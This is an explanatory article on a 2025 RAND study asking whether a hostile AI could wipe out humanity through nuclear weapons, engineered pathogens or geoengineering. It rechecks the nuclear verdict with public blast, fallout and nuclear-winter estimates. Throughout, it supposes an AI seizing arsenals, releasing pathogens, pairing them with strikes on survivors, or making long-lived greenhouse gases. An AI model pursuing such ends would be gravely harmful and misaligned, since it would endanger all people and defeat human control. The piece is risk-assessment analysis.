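# The RAND study by Michael Vermeer on whether AI could cause human extinction with nuclear weapons

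## What the RAND study asked and how it tested the question

The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published the report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* on May 6, 2025. Michael J. D. Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon asked whether an AI that tried to kill every human being could succeed. They considered nuclear weapons, pathogens, and geoengineering, which is the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. They concluded that nuclear weapons would most likely leave survivors, even if an AI could fire all of them. Their findings on pathogens and geoengineering were less reassuring.

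RAND is a nonprofit best known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War. In work sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, RAND (2024) had already assessed six global hazards: AI, nuclear war, asteroids, severe pandemics, climate change and supervolcanoes. Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at RAND, proposed the extinction project. His co-authors are an engineer and a mathematician. Vermeer (2025) explained how the project came about in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an opinion article that *Scientific American* published on the same day as the report. AI researchers were saying in surveys that human extinction was a plausible outcome of their work. Hundreds of them had also signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. (Vermeer dates the statement to 2024, but the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit,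 released it in May 2023.) Vermeer found pandemics and nuclear war more tangible worries than AI doom. Since RAND takes large threats seriously, he wanted to find out whether AI belonged in the same category.

Vermeer notes that forecasters often give AI a chance of between 0 and 10 percent of causing human extinction by 2100, and he writes that his team doubted the value of such figures for making policy or reducing risk. The article does not explain why, but one likely reason is that an official cannot learn from a figure like 5 percent which weapon to secure or which safeguard is missing. Nobody can check the figure against a track record, either. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), quotes a blunter complaint, that people who offer such odds are "just giving you their gut feeling". The team used scenarios instead, which are easier to debate. Two people can dispute how much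 farmland a given number of warheads would contaminate without first agreeing on what AI will be like in 2080. But scenarios do not yield probabilities, so the team could judge whether a route to extinction looked possible and could not say how likely anyone was to take it.

The extinction study was a scenario analysis. Vermeer and his coauthors worked out what an AI would have to do to kill everyone by a given route, then looked for whatever would stop it. Some press coverage mislabeled this method. The Sociable, in *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), called the study a wargame and its three scenarios simulations. In a wargame, players make decisions as events unfold. Vermeer later helped write up an exercise like that. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants sat as a mock committee of the US National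 Security Council and had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

### A hypothesis built to be refuted

The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. The reasoning, according to Vermeer, was that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have. The team leaned toward this view, but Vermeer writes that they "swallowed" their skepticism about AI and set out to detail how an AI could kill everyone.

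The researchers worked this way round because the hypothesis denies that something exists, so one sound example would refute it, but no number of failed attempts could prove it. Proving it would have required ruling out every possible scenario, including those no human has thought of, and they examined three. The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that a future AI need not keep to those three, which is logically correct. Failing to find a working scenario is weak evidence of safety, and how weak depends on how thorough the search was.

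The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. A plausible scenario is not enough, because the threat has to be beyond reasonable dispute. A team could therefore find many reasons for concern without refuting its hypothesis, which is close to what happened with pathogens.

The nuclear part of the study tests the worst case, which makes it stronger than a search that simply failed to find a path to extinction. Vermeer assumes that an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by the nine nuclear-armed states. He then asks whether the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter (the cooling that follows when soot from burning cities blocks sunlight) would kill everyone. If the entire stockpile cannot do it, no scheme for seizing or triggering part of it can either, so the study doesn't need to foresee every scheme. The same reasoning doesn't work for pathogens,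 because there is no fixed stock of them to add up. The argument covers only nuclear weapons used alone, and only the warheads that exist now, not those that a state or an AI might build later. It also depends on the accuracy of the physical estimates.

### What counts as extinction, and why motive was left out

In this study, extinction means the death of every human being. Vermeer and his co-authors did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of civilization, and he writes that they were interested "only in a complete wipeout of our species". A war that killed 99 percent of humanity would not qualify, because roughly 80 million people would still be alive. The study also does not cover slower harms, such as the one Benjamin Boudreaux, one of Vermeer's colleagues, raised at a panel that RAND described in a March 2024 newsletter. Boudreaux said his own concern was a "slow-moving catastrophe"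 in which AI gradually wears down institutions and human agency.

Vermeer sets a low threshold for survival, reasoning that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Even a hypothetical pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people, he points out, would leave more than 800,000 survivors in a world of over eight billion. Vermeer doesn't take the arithmetic further, but cutting 8.2 billion people down to 3,000 would require killing about 99.99996 percent of them, missing no more than one in 2.7 million. Each further reduction is harder than the last, because the people still alive are increasingly those on remote islands, in polar stations or in sealed shelters.

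The number of survivors doesn't show whether they could find food and one another, though. If deaths fell evenly, a city of a million would have a hundred people left, and 800,000 survivors spread that thinly across the planet would not form a single population. The RAND authors concede, in a passage that The Sociable quotes, that the risk of extinction could stay high even if enough people lived to carry on the species, because the survivors would be much less able to withstand the next disaster. That disaster could be natural. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of research on the subject, notes that the Earth's past includes cataclysms that might have wiped out humans had they occurred today. A finding that some people would outlive a nuclear war and its direct aftermath is therefore much weaker evidence that humans would survive the following thousand years.

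The authors also left out motive, asking whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone but not whether it would try. This let them avoid the most contested subject in the field, which is whether developers can give advanced systems the goals they intend. Even the Existential Risk Observatory, which rejected the study's conclusion, approved of the focus on what an AI could do. Because of this focus, a finding that a route is open doesn't show how likely an AI is to take it, while a route found to be closed is closed whatever the AI's goals. The ceiling argument about warheads is about nuclear weapons rather than AI in particular, since it would apply equally to a human who somehow controlled every arsenal on Earth.

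Vermeer considers a hypothetical AI and assumes it has whatever capabilities it would need, including control of physical systems and the ability to keep operating after its human maintainers are dead. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing a loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct, stop or overrule an AI.

### The verdicts on the three routes

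| Route | Verdict | Main obstacle for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Most likely fall short of extinction | People are too numerous and dispersed, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland |
| Pathogens | The authors could not rule out extinction | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them |
| Geoengineering | Potent greenhouse gases could suffice | The AI would have to organize production on a vast scale without anyone stopping it |

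Vermeer's *Scientific American* article sounds slightly more cautious about nuclear weapons than the report. It says the effects of the full stockpile would "most likely" fall short of extinction, and an AI-initiated nuclear war would "probably" not kill every human being. In the report, as The Sociable quotes it, the authors write that they "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". That describes the result of their search, and neither statement rules out extinction by nuclear war.

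On pathogens, by contrast, the article treats extinction as more plausible than the report does. In the article, Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. He says that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality near 100 percent, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. In the report, Vermeer and his coauthors were "not able to determine" whether the scenario presents a likely extinction risk, and they left the possibility open. In both texts, the obstacle to extinction is that the last few communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening.

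Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer says ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would not be enough to cause extinction, because people would move to places that remained habitable, as far as the poles if necessary. But industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic humans produce each year, would heat the planet until no habitable place was left, according to Vermeer. The authors call this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The falsification is only potential because the hypothesis concerns AI. The gases would be dangerous whoever produced them, and the authors say it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in bringing the extinction about.

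Each of these conclusions covers only one route to extinction, but the authors recognized that a capable attacker might combine them. In another passage that The Sociable reproduces, they write that an engineered pathogen might not need to stay more than 99 percent lethal if its release came with nuclear strikes on the surviving population centers. The warheads would then have to kill only those whom the disease had missed and who still lived close together, a case that the conclusion about nuclear weapons does not cover.

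The authors set motive aside at the start but returned to it in their conclusion. They found that extinction was not plausible in any of the three scenarios unless an actor deliberately sought it, and that even then the actor would face significant constraints. On this view, an accidental nuclear war could be catastrophic without causing human extinction.

### What the authors recommended

Vermeer bases his advice mostly on the possible routes to extinction. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, because these would improve humanity's chances whether the threat came from an AI or from people. Although he argues that all nuclear warheads together would probably not cause extinction, his call for fewer of them fits the report's remarks on combined attacks and weakened survivors. A smaller stockpile would leave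 more people alive and in better condition to face whatever came next.

Vermeer also supports research on AI safety. He argues that it is worthwhile even for readers who do not believe in the extinction risk, because the same responsible development practices would reduce other harms from AI that are less serious but more certain to occur.

Vermeer opposes a halt to AI development. The argument for a halt rests on the precautionary principle, the idea that when the possible harm is great enough, people should hold back even without proof that it will occur. Vermeer answers that shutting AI down makes sense only for people who care little about its benefits, and that most people care a great deal about them. He says they should not give up those benefits to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe", even one as consequential as extinction.

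This is the part of his argument that the study supports least. Weighing the benefits of AI against a possible catastrophe requires at least a rough idea of how likely the catastrophe is, and the team declined to put a number on that. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10 percent and someone who thinks it is one in a million could both accept every finding about warheads, pathogens and gases and still disagree about whether to stop.

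## Explosions and fallout: how much of the world the existing warheads could reach

Vermeer lets his hypothetical AI launch the entire global stockpile, which is more firepower than any state would have in a real war. He still expects survivors. In Scientific American, he writes that humans are "far too plentiful and dispersed" for the explosions to hit everyone directly, and that there are too few warheads to "fully irradiate" the world's usable farmland. He shows no calculation for either claim, but public figures are enough to check both. The dispersal claim holds by a wide margin, but the farmland claim is a closer call than it sounds, because it depends on how powerful the average warhead is and how much radiation counts as irradiating the land.

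### Counting the warheads

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a page the Federation of American Scientists has since updated, puts the global stockpile at about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at air bases, ready for use. Stored warheads also belong to the armed forces but are kept in depots, and retired ones await dismantlement.

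| Country | Deployed | Stored | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 0 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 0 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 0 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

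(The federation's table lists zero deployed warheads for India, but its other figures imply about 12.) *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the same totals, but this isn't independent confirmation because the same two analysts lead both counts. All of these figures are estimates, since most governments keep their numbers secret.

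Only a third of the warheads are deployed, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 are on high alert. An AI that took over every launch system would still need people or machines to fetch the other two-thirds from storage and mount them on missiles or aircraft. Even then, many could not reach remote targets. Russia's 1,794 nonstrategic warheads, for example, are all in storage and meant for short-range systems.

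A real war would probably use even fewer warheads. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found that states would more likely fire around half of an arsenal than all of it, and its largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads. But that finding is about governments with military aims, so it is weak evidence of what an attacker trying to kill everyone would do.

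### What the explosions could cover

Engineers measure blast by overpressure, the pressure above normal atmospheric pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). According to a US government table reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a one-megaton air burst produces 20 psi at 1.3 kilometers, enough to flatten reinforced concrete. The usual threshold for counting a city as destroyed is 5 psi, enough to knock down most houses. *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the user landfish, uses the online simulator NUKEMAP to calculate that a one-megaton explosion produces at least 5 psi within a radius of 7.03 kilometers, an area of 155 square kilometers.

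Most warheads are smaller than that. landfish guesses that the average yield (the energy an explosion releases) is closer to 100 kilotons. To convert between yields, Glasstone and Dolan's *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the standard handbook, gives a simple rule:

d = d₁ × W^(1/3)

Here d₁ is the distance at which a one-kiloton explosion produces a given overpressure, and d is the distance for a yield of W kilotons. The distance grows with the cube root of the yield because the energy spreads through a volume, which grows with the cube of the radius. A warhead with a tenth of the yield therefore produces the same overpressure out to 46 percent of the radius and over 22 percent of the area.

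The totals below, which are not RAND's, come from scaling the 7.03-kilometer radius and multiplying the resulting area by 12,187 warheads. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometers of land, of which about 48 million are farmland, including pasture.

| | If every warhead is 100 kilotons | If every warhead is 1 megaton |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the 5 psi circle | 3.3 km | 7.0 km |
| Area per warhead | 33 km² | 155 km² |
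| Area for the whole stockpile | 410,000 km² | 1.9 million km² |
| Share of all land | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Share of farmland | 0.9% | 3.9% |

These figures overstate the damage in some ways, since they assume that no warhead fails and no two circles overlap, but they also understate it because heat can kill beyond the 5 psi line. *Cheap Method for Shielding a City from Rocket and Nuclear Warhead Impacts* (2008) lists a radius of 0.6 kilometers for both severe burns and 5 psi in a one-kiloton explosion. At 20 megatons, it lists 38 kilometers for burns and 17 for 5 psi. Tripling the 100-kiloton total to allow for burns and fires would still give less than 1 percent of the world's land. Even the 70,300 warheads that existed at the Cold War peak in 1986 would have flattened only 1.6 percent of it at 100 kilotons each.

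### Where the people are

These percentages do not show how many people would survive, because a small share of the land can hold a large share of the people. At 5,000 people per square kilometer, a round figure for a dense city, the 410,000 square kilometers inside the 5 psi circles would hold about two billion people. An attacker with perfect aim could therefore reach a quarter of humanity while hitting 0.3 percent of the land.

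landfish understates this danger through a slip. The post gives the Earth's land area as 510 million square kilometers, which is the area of the whole planet, oceans included. It then takes 2 percent of that as urban, or 10.2 million square kilometers, and concludes that 14,000 one-megaton warheads could destroy only about a fifth of the world's urban area. Two percent of the actual land is 3 million square kilometers, and the same warheads could cover nearly three-quarters of it. The post also expects Africa and South America to escape because they would be neutral in a war. An AI trying to kill everyone would have no reason to spare them.

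Vermeer's conclusion still holds after both corrections, because each warhead would kill far fewer people once the cities were destroyed. By United Nations estimates, about 45 percent of people live in cities, 36 percent in towns and 19 percent in the countryside. If the attacker killed everyone in every city and town, which is well beyond what the circles could cover at 100 kilotons, about 1.6 billion people would remain. A 100-kiloton warhead that exploded over countryside with 100 people per square kilometer would have about 3,300 people inside its circle. Using the whole stockpile this way would reach about 41 million people, less than 3 percent of the rural population, and would leave no warheads for the cities.

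At least a fifth of humanity, and more realistically three-quarters, lives outside any area the explosions could cover. Many people inside the areas hit would also survive, since 5 psi of overpressure destroys houses without killing everyone in them. Vermeer sets the threshold for the survival of the species at a few thousand people.

### How fallout forms and how fast it fades

Fallout threatens dispersed people much more than blast does, because the wind carries it. The fireball contains fission products, which are the radioactive fragments of split uranium or plutonium atoms, and other material made radioactive by absorbing neutrons. If the fireball touches the ground, it lifts soil into the cloud. Radioactive vapor condenses on the soil grains, which are heavy enough to fall within about a day, in a long plume downwind.

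A warhead that explodes too high for its fireball to touch the ground digs no crater and, according to Atomic Archive, produces negligible immediate fallout. Its radioactive particles are so fine that many stay aloft for months or longer and lose most of their radioactivity before they land. An attacker must therefore choose, for each warhead, between a high burst, which flattens the most houses, and a ground burst, which contaminates the most land. An estimate of the total area affected can't count both the largest blast area and the largest fallout area for the same warhead.

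The danger to a person depends on the dose, here measured in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A dose of about 400 rads within a short time kills roughly half of those who receive it. Civil defense planners estimate how quickly the danger fades with the seven-ten rule: each time the hours since the explosion multiply by seven, the dose rate falls to a tenth. The rule approximates a formula in which the rate falls with time to the power of 1.2. For a place that starts at 1,000 rads per hour, it gives the following:

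| Time since the explosion | Dose rate (rads per hour) |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 |
| 7 hours | 100 |
| 49 hours (2 days) | 10 |
| 343 hours (2 weeks) | 1 |
| 2,401 hours (14 weeks) | 0.1 |

landfish calculates that a one-megaton ground burst would put about 8,000 square kilometers above 100 rads per hour, and assumes that this would kill nearly everyone without shelter. That is probably too pessimistic. Fallout maps usually state the rate one hour after the explosion, and at that starting rate the formula gives a total of about 340 rads over two weeks for someone who never goes indoors. Fewer than half of the people exposed that way would die. Far downwind the dose would be smaller still, because the fallout would take hours to arrive and would decay on the way.

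A basement that blocked nine-tenths of the radiation would cut the two-week dose to 34 rads. In the 1,140 square kilometers closer to the explosion, where radiation starts above 1,000 rads per hour, the same basement would still let through 340 rads or more. According to draft training slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, adequate shelter prevents most severe fallout injuries, but many American homes do not provide it.

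### Are there too few warheads to irradiate the farmland?

The same contour can be used to roughly test Vermeer's second claim. The contaminated area grows roughly in proportion to yield, because the quantity of fission products does. If one megaton contaminates 8,000 square kilometers, 100 kilotons contaminates about 800. Exploding the whole stockpile at ground level would then contaminate 9.7 million square kilometers, an area equal to a fifth of the world's farmland.

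That supports Vermeer, but by a smaller margin than his wording suggests. Only about 16 million of the 48 million square kilometers of farmland grow crops, and the fallout would cover 60 percent of that cropland if the attacker ignored pasture. If every warhead yielded one megaton, the fallout would cover 97 million square kilometers, twice the area of all the farmland on Earth. An average yield of about 490 kilotons would be enough to cover all farmland, and about 165 kilotons would be enough for cropland alone.

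In practice, an attacker could not spread fallout evenly over the world's farmland. Plumes follow the wind, overlap and drift over forest, desert and sea. Large warheads also get much of their energy from fusion, which leaves no fission products.

Vermeer does not say what dose counts as irradiating a field, and the dose matters more than the area. Land that starts at 100 rads per hour falls to 0.01 rads per hour after 14 weeks. By the same formula, a farmer who stayed outdoors day and night from then until the end of the year would absorb about 24 rads, far too little to kill quickly. Survivors would lose a harvest in many places, but most of the land would become workable again.

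Some contamination would last much longer. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) notes that isotopes such as strontium-90 can remain a hazard for decades, and crops take strontium up from the soil. People who ate them would face a higher risk of cancer, but they could still live long enough to raise children, and they would be unlikely to refuse the food if the alternative was starvation. A low enough threshold for "irradiated" land would make the area an attacker could irradiate far larger than these figures suggest, but the doses on the added land would not wipe out the people living there. Even if Vermeer were wrong about the farmland, extinction would not follow unless something else stopped the crops from growing, as soot in the stratosphere might.

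### Warheads built for longer-lasting fallout

Survivors can mostly wait out ordinary fallout, but two weeks in a basement would do very little against fallout from a salted bomb. In such a bomb, a material such as cobalt would surround the nuclear charge, absorb neutrons and turn into a radioactive isotope with a half-life of just over five years.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the forum post, argued that a different warhead composition could greatly increase the radiation effects, and that the United States and China could build millions of warheads in a decade or so if they spent as heavily as in the 1950s. In reply, landfish said that altered warheads would have lower yields and would break with 70 years of practice. According to the post, material that decays slowly also gives off its radiation slowly, so an attacker needs more of it to reach a deadly dose rate. A salted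 arsenal that covered the Earth would probably cost as much as the largest nuclear arsenals ever built.

Vermeer's article does not discuss salted bombs, which are warheads altered to produce more lasting fallout, and its claim about farmland covers only warheads "in existence". RAND's 2024 assessment had considered salted bombs. It found no sign that any nuclear state had deployed one, and it cited a RAND analyst who in 1965 judged cobalt bombs impractical. The assessment judged that contaminating the whole planet to the point of extinction would take the equivalent of an arsenal orders of magnitude larger than those of the Cold War, but it did not rule out extinction if someone built and fired an arsenal expressly to wipe out humanity.

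A hostile AI of the kind Vermeer imagines would have that goal, but it would not have the weapons. To get them, it would have to rebuild thousands of warheads or manufacture new ones, and people would have years to notice such a large industrial project. A large enough number of ordinary warheads might work as well as cobalt. By the rough figures above, a million 100-kiloton warheads could expose 800 million square kilometers to more than 100 rads, an area more than five times the Earth's land. Vermeer's argument can therefore be relied on only while the stockpile stays near its present size. Shulman, who pressed the point about future arsenals, still put the chance that nuclear weapons alone would directly cause extinction by 2100 at well under 0.1 percent.

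## Nuclear winter: what the climate models say about survivors

Blast and fallout would spare most of the countryside, but soot from burning cities could spread around the globe and dim the sunlight that crops need. Vermeer argues in Scientific American that this would not cause human extinction, because even an AI that targeted the most fuel-dense places on Earth would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Published soot estimates support this comparison, but it doesn't show how much soot humans could survive. Models of climate and food give better grounds for expecting survivors.

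### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can ignite material kilometers away. The blast wave that follows puts out some fires and starts others in the rubble. Where there is enough to burn, the fires may merge into a firestorm, a huge fire whose rising hot air draws in wind from all sides. According to the National Academies, these fires could emit many times more particles than the mushroom cloud contains.

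The effect on the climate depends on how high the soot rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain washes most of it out within days or weeks. The stratosphere above has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Soot can also climb by absorbing sunlight and warming the air around it, which then rises. Smoke from Canadian forest fires climbed this way in 2017, from about 12 to 23 kilometers in two months. But the smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed low and did not cool the planet.

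Soot in the stratosphere would spread over both hemispheres and absorb sunlight before it reached the ground. Land would cool quickly and the oceans more slowly. Less water would evaporate, so less rain would fall. According to the National Academies, the first disruptions to rainfall would come after 10 to 14 days. The research review *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* reports that the cooling would begin within weeks and peak two to three years after the war. Frosts would shorten or eliminate the growing season, and people would starve as stored food ran out.

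### The 150-teragram case

Scientists first modeled nuclear winter in the early 1980s. Later studies softened the most extreme predictions, as Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, but still found that a war between the superpowers would cool the whole planet. The scenario researchers now cite most often is a war between the United States and Russia that puts 150 teragrams (Tg), or 150 million metric tons, of soot into the upper atmosphere.

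Alan Robock of Rutgers University and his colleagues simulated this case in 2007. The Earth cooled by 7 to 8 degrees Celsius on average, more than in the last ice age, and rainfall fell by 45 percent. Joshua Coupe and colleagues repeated the simulation in 2019 with a more detailed model, which covered the atmosphere up to 140 kilometers and let soot particles grow and fall out. The soot cleared sooner than in the 2007 simulation, but the cooling in the first few years was even greater. In both simulations, summer temperatures dropped below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere. This agreement supports the climate physics, but both teams assumed 150 Tg of soot and did not simulate the fires that would have to produce it.

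In *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), Lili Xia and colleagues modeled how six amounts of soot would affect the climate, crops and fisheries, then estimated how many people would have no food at the end of the second year.

| Soot | Warheads used | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 0.3 billion |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 0.9 billion |
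| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. In the last row, calories from the world's crops fall by about 90 percent within three to four years. Even then, roughly a billion people survive out of the 2010 population that Xia's team used. That is hundreds of thousands of times the few thousand that Vermeer considers enough.

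That billion is a rough estimate at best. The count stops after two years, when some of the worst harvests are still to come. It also assumes that each country rations its food so that as many people as possible get just enough to live on. On the other hand, it assumes that international trade stops and that farmers do little to adapt.

Later studies suggest that the 150 Tg case would be somewhat worse for farming. Charles Bardeen and colleagues found in 2021 that the heated stratosphere would lose up to 75 percent of its ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Yuning Shi and colleagues estimated in 2025 that corn production would fall by 80 percent from cold and darkness, and by 87 percent with ultraviolet damage included.

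### Would that much soot reach the stratosphere?

The estimates of Robock and his longtime collaborator Owen Toon rest on a multiplication:

soot = burned area × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that becomes soot × share of the soot that stays up

Jon Reisner of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, doubts the last factor. In *A Preliminary Examination of the Injection of Soot into the Stratosphere* (2015), he argued that the fraction reaching the stratosphere is a primary factor in what follows. In 2018 he and his colleagues simulated an exchange of 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons between India and Pakistan, including the fireballs, city fires and smoke plumes. The fires produced 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below the 5 Tg that Toon's group had assumed, but most of it stayed below about 12 kilometers, where weather soon removed it. None of the runs based on the simulated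 fires produced a nuclear winter.

The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with the full 5 Tg of soot placed high in the atmosphere, and got cooling similar to what Robock's group had found. So the two sides mostly agree on how much soot at that height would cool the climate, but disagree on how much soot the fires would put there.

Robock, Toon and Bardeen replied that the Los Alamos team had modeled a suburban area with too little fuel for a firestorm. The team then tried a much heavier fuel load, more than 72 grams per square centimeter, and this time got a firestorm, but only about 6 percent of the soot reached the stratosphere. In 2020, scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, concluded that with enough fuel, the smoke would rise high enough to cool the planet. But their plume model did not simulate the removal of soot as the smoke rose.

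Ross, a historian, sees institutional interests behind the dispute. The weapons laboratories benefit from a nuclear posture that would be harder to defend if a successful first strike also starved the attacker. The motive may be real, but it isn't evidence about how high smoke rises, and the Livermore result doesn't fit a simple split between laboratories and universities. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* makes the more useful complaint that Los Alamos has not made its data and code easily available, so outsiders can't reproduce its calculations.

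The National Academies published an independent assessment in June 2025 at the request of the US Congress. The committee did no modeling. It set out four scenarios for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and did not estimate how much soot or cooling any of them would cause. It also did not say which side was right. It found the most uncertainty in how cities would burn and how societies would respond to the damage. It recommended that research groups run their models on common scenarios and compare the results. A United Nations panel is due to report on the same subject in 2027.

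The committee also wanted less attention to extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. If warheads produced soot at the rate Xia's team assumed, 2,000 of them would make about 68 Tg. The true figure would probably be lower because, as The Cipher Brief notes, the committee expected most strikes to be aimed at military targets. Delta_this, an anonymous commenter on the forum The Motte, similarly objects that the 150 Tg case needs 4,400 explosions over separate dense urban areas, each starting a firestorm.

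These are good reasons to doubt that a war between states would produce 150 Tg, but they matter much less for an attacker who picks targets for the fuel they contain. Vermeer's conclusion about survivors is stronger if the Los Alamos results are right, but it has to hold at 150 Tg and above if they are wrong.

### The comparison with the asteroid

Vermeer gives no figures for either side of his comparison. At the rate Xia's team assumed, 12,187 warheads of 100 kilotons would produce about 415 Tg of soot. That estimate is probably too high, because the attacker would run out of dense cities and have to burn places with less fuel.

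Many warheads are larger than 100 kilotons, so it helps to check the figure against the fuel available. About 3.7 billion people live in cities. Toon's group has assumed roughly 11 metric tons of burnable material per person, and that about 1.6 percent of it turns to soot. At those rates, burning every city would produce about 650 Tg of soot. Forests, towns and oil depots could add to that, but the total is unlikely to reach many thousands of Tg.

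Most estimates of the asteroid's soot are larger. In 2017, Bardeen and colleagues simulated the impact with 15,000 Tg, an amount that geologists had inferred from soot in rocks of that age. In 2016, Kunio Kaiho and colleagues explained the extinction with around 1,500 Tg. The 150 Tg case is therefore 1 to 10 percent of the asteroid's soot, and 650 Tg is 4 to 43 percent. Vermeer's statement is correct on either estimate, but on the lower one the asteroid produced only a little more than twice as much soot as the 650 Tg case.

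Even with a wide margin, we would still know little about the threshold for humans. The very large amount of soot from the impact, along with dust and sulfur, was enough to wipe out about three-quarters of all species, but smaller amounts might have been enough too.

Harm does not shrink in proportion to soot, because the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough, according to the National Academies. Bardeen's asteroid simulation used a hundred times as much soot as the 150 Tg case. The land cooled by up to 28 degrees and the oceans by up to 11, only a few times the average cooling in the 150 Tg case.

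Dinosaurs are also a poor guide to what humans can endure, because humans can store grain, light fires and sail to warmer coasts. Human body size would still be a disadvantage, since few land animals heavier than about 25 kilograms survived the impact.

Estimates of light loss support Vermeer's conclusion better. Bardeen's team found that 15,000 Tg of soot would have made photosynthesis impossible for more than a year. In the worst nuclear cases that the National Academies reviewed, the light available to marine plants falls by up to 50 percent. That would be disastrous for farming, but some plants would keep growing, and a few thousand people would need only a small fraction of the world's harvest. The argument is weaker above 150 Tg, where Xia's famine estimates stop. The whole stockpile might produce 400 to 650 Tg, so those estimates can't be used to work out how many people would survive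 Vermeer's own worst case.

### Where people might still eat

*Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* (2015), by Steven Starr, then at the University of Missouri, contains one of the bleakest forecasts. Starr wrote that most humans and large animals would starve in a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Despite the title, "most" leaves room for survivors. A mass extinction is the loss of many species, and nearly all humans could die in one without humanity going extinct. Starr and Vermeer differ greatly in tone, but this forecast doesn't contradict Vermeer's conclusion.

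People in the far south are the most likely to survive. The Southern Hemisphere has fewer targets and more ocean, which loses heat slowly and keeps nearby land milder. In Xia's 150 Tg case, Australia can still feed its people, largely because wheat still grows there. In 2022, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared islands as possible refuges and ranked Australia and New Zealand among the best places to survive, along with Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

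Living there would still be hard. These countries import fuel, machinery and medicines, and they might face more refugees than they could feed. Bardeen's ozone study also projects extreme levels of ultraviolet light in the far south during several summers. An attacker trying to cause extinction could also target the refuges, although it would then have fewer warheads to burn fuel-rich cities elsewhere.

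Fishing would help some coastal communities but could not replace farming. Kim Scherrer and colleagues found in 2020 that the world's catch would fall by up to 29 percent after a US-Russia war. Fishing harder could raise the catch by about 30 percent for a year or two, but then it would crash. Farmers could also move crops toward the equator or plant varieties that ripen faster. Shi's team found that suitable varieties would raise corn production by about 10 percent compared with no adaptation, a small gain against a loss of 80 percent.

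The world's grain stocks cover about three to four months of normal use. If only a tenth of the population were left to share them, they would last around three years, about long enough to get past the coldest period. But some of the grain would burn in cities or spoil in silos, and people who later starved would eat much of it before they died.

None of these measures would save billions of people unless trade and government held up far better than seems likely. But humans would go extinct only if every measure failed everywhere, including in the places with the mildest climate and the most food per person, and the model results for 150 Tg give little reason to expect that.

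### What the Lancet commission meant by extinction

A commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* reached a more alarming judgment in its report on global threats to health, published on October 11, 2026. Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the commission singled out two of its 17 threats as having "extinction potential" before 2100: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious use of AI, including to create biological weapons. The commission considered both improbable. Its co-chair Natalia Kanem spoke of a "non-zero risk of human extinction", according to Anderson (2026) in *Is The World Ending?*.

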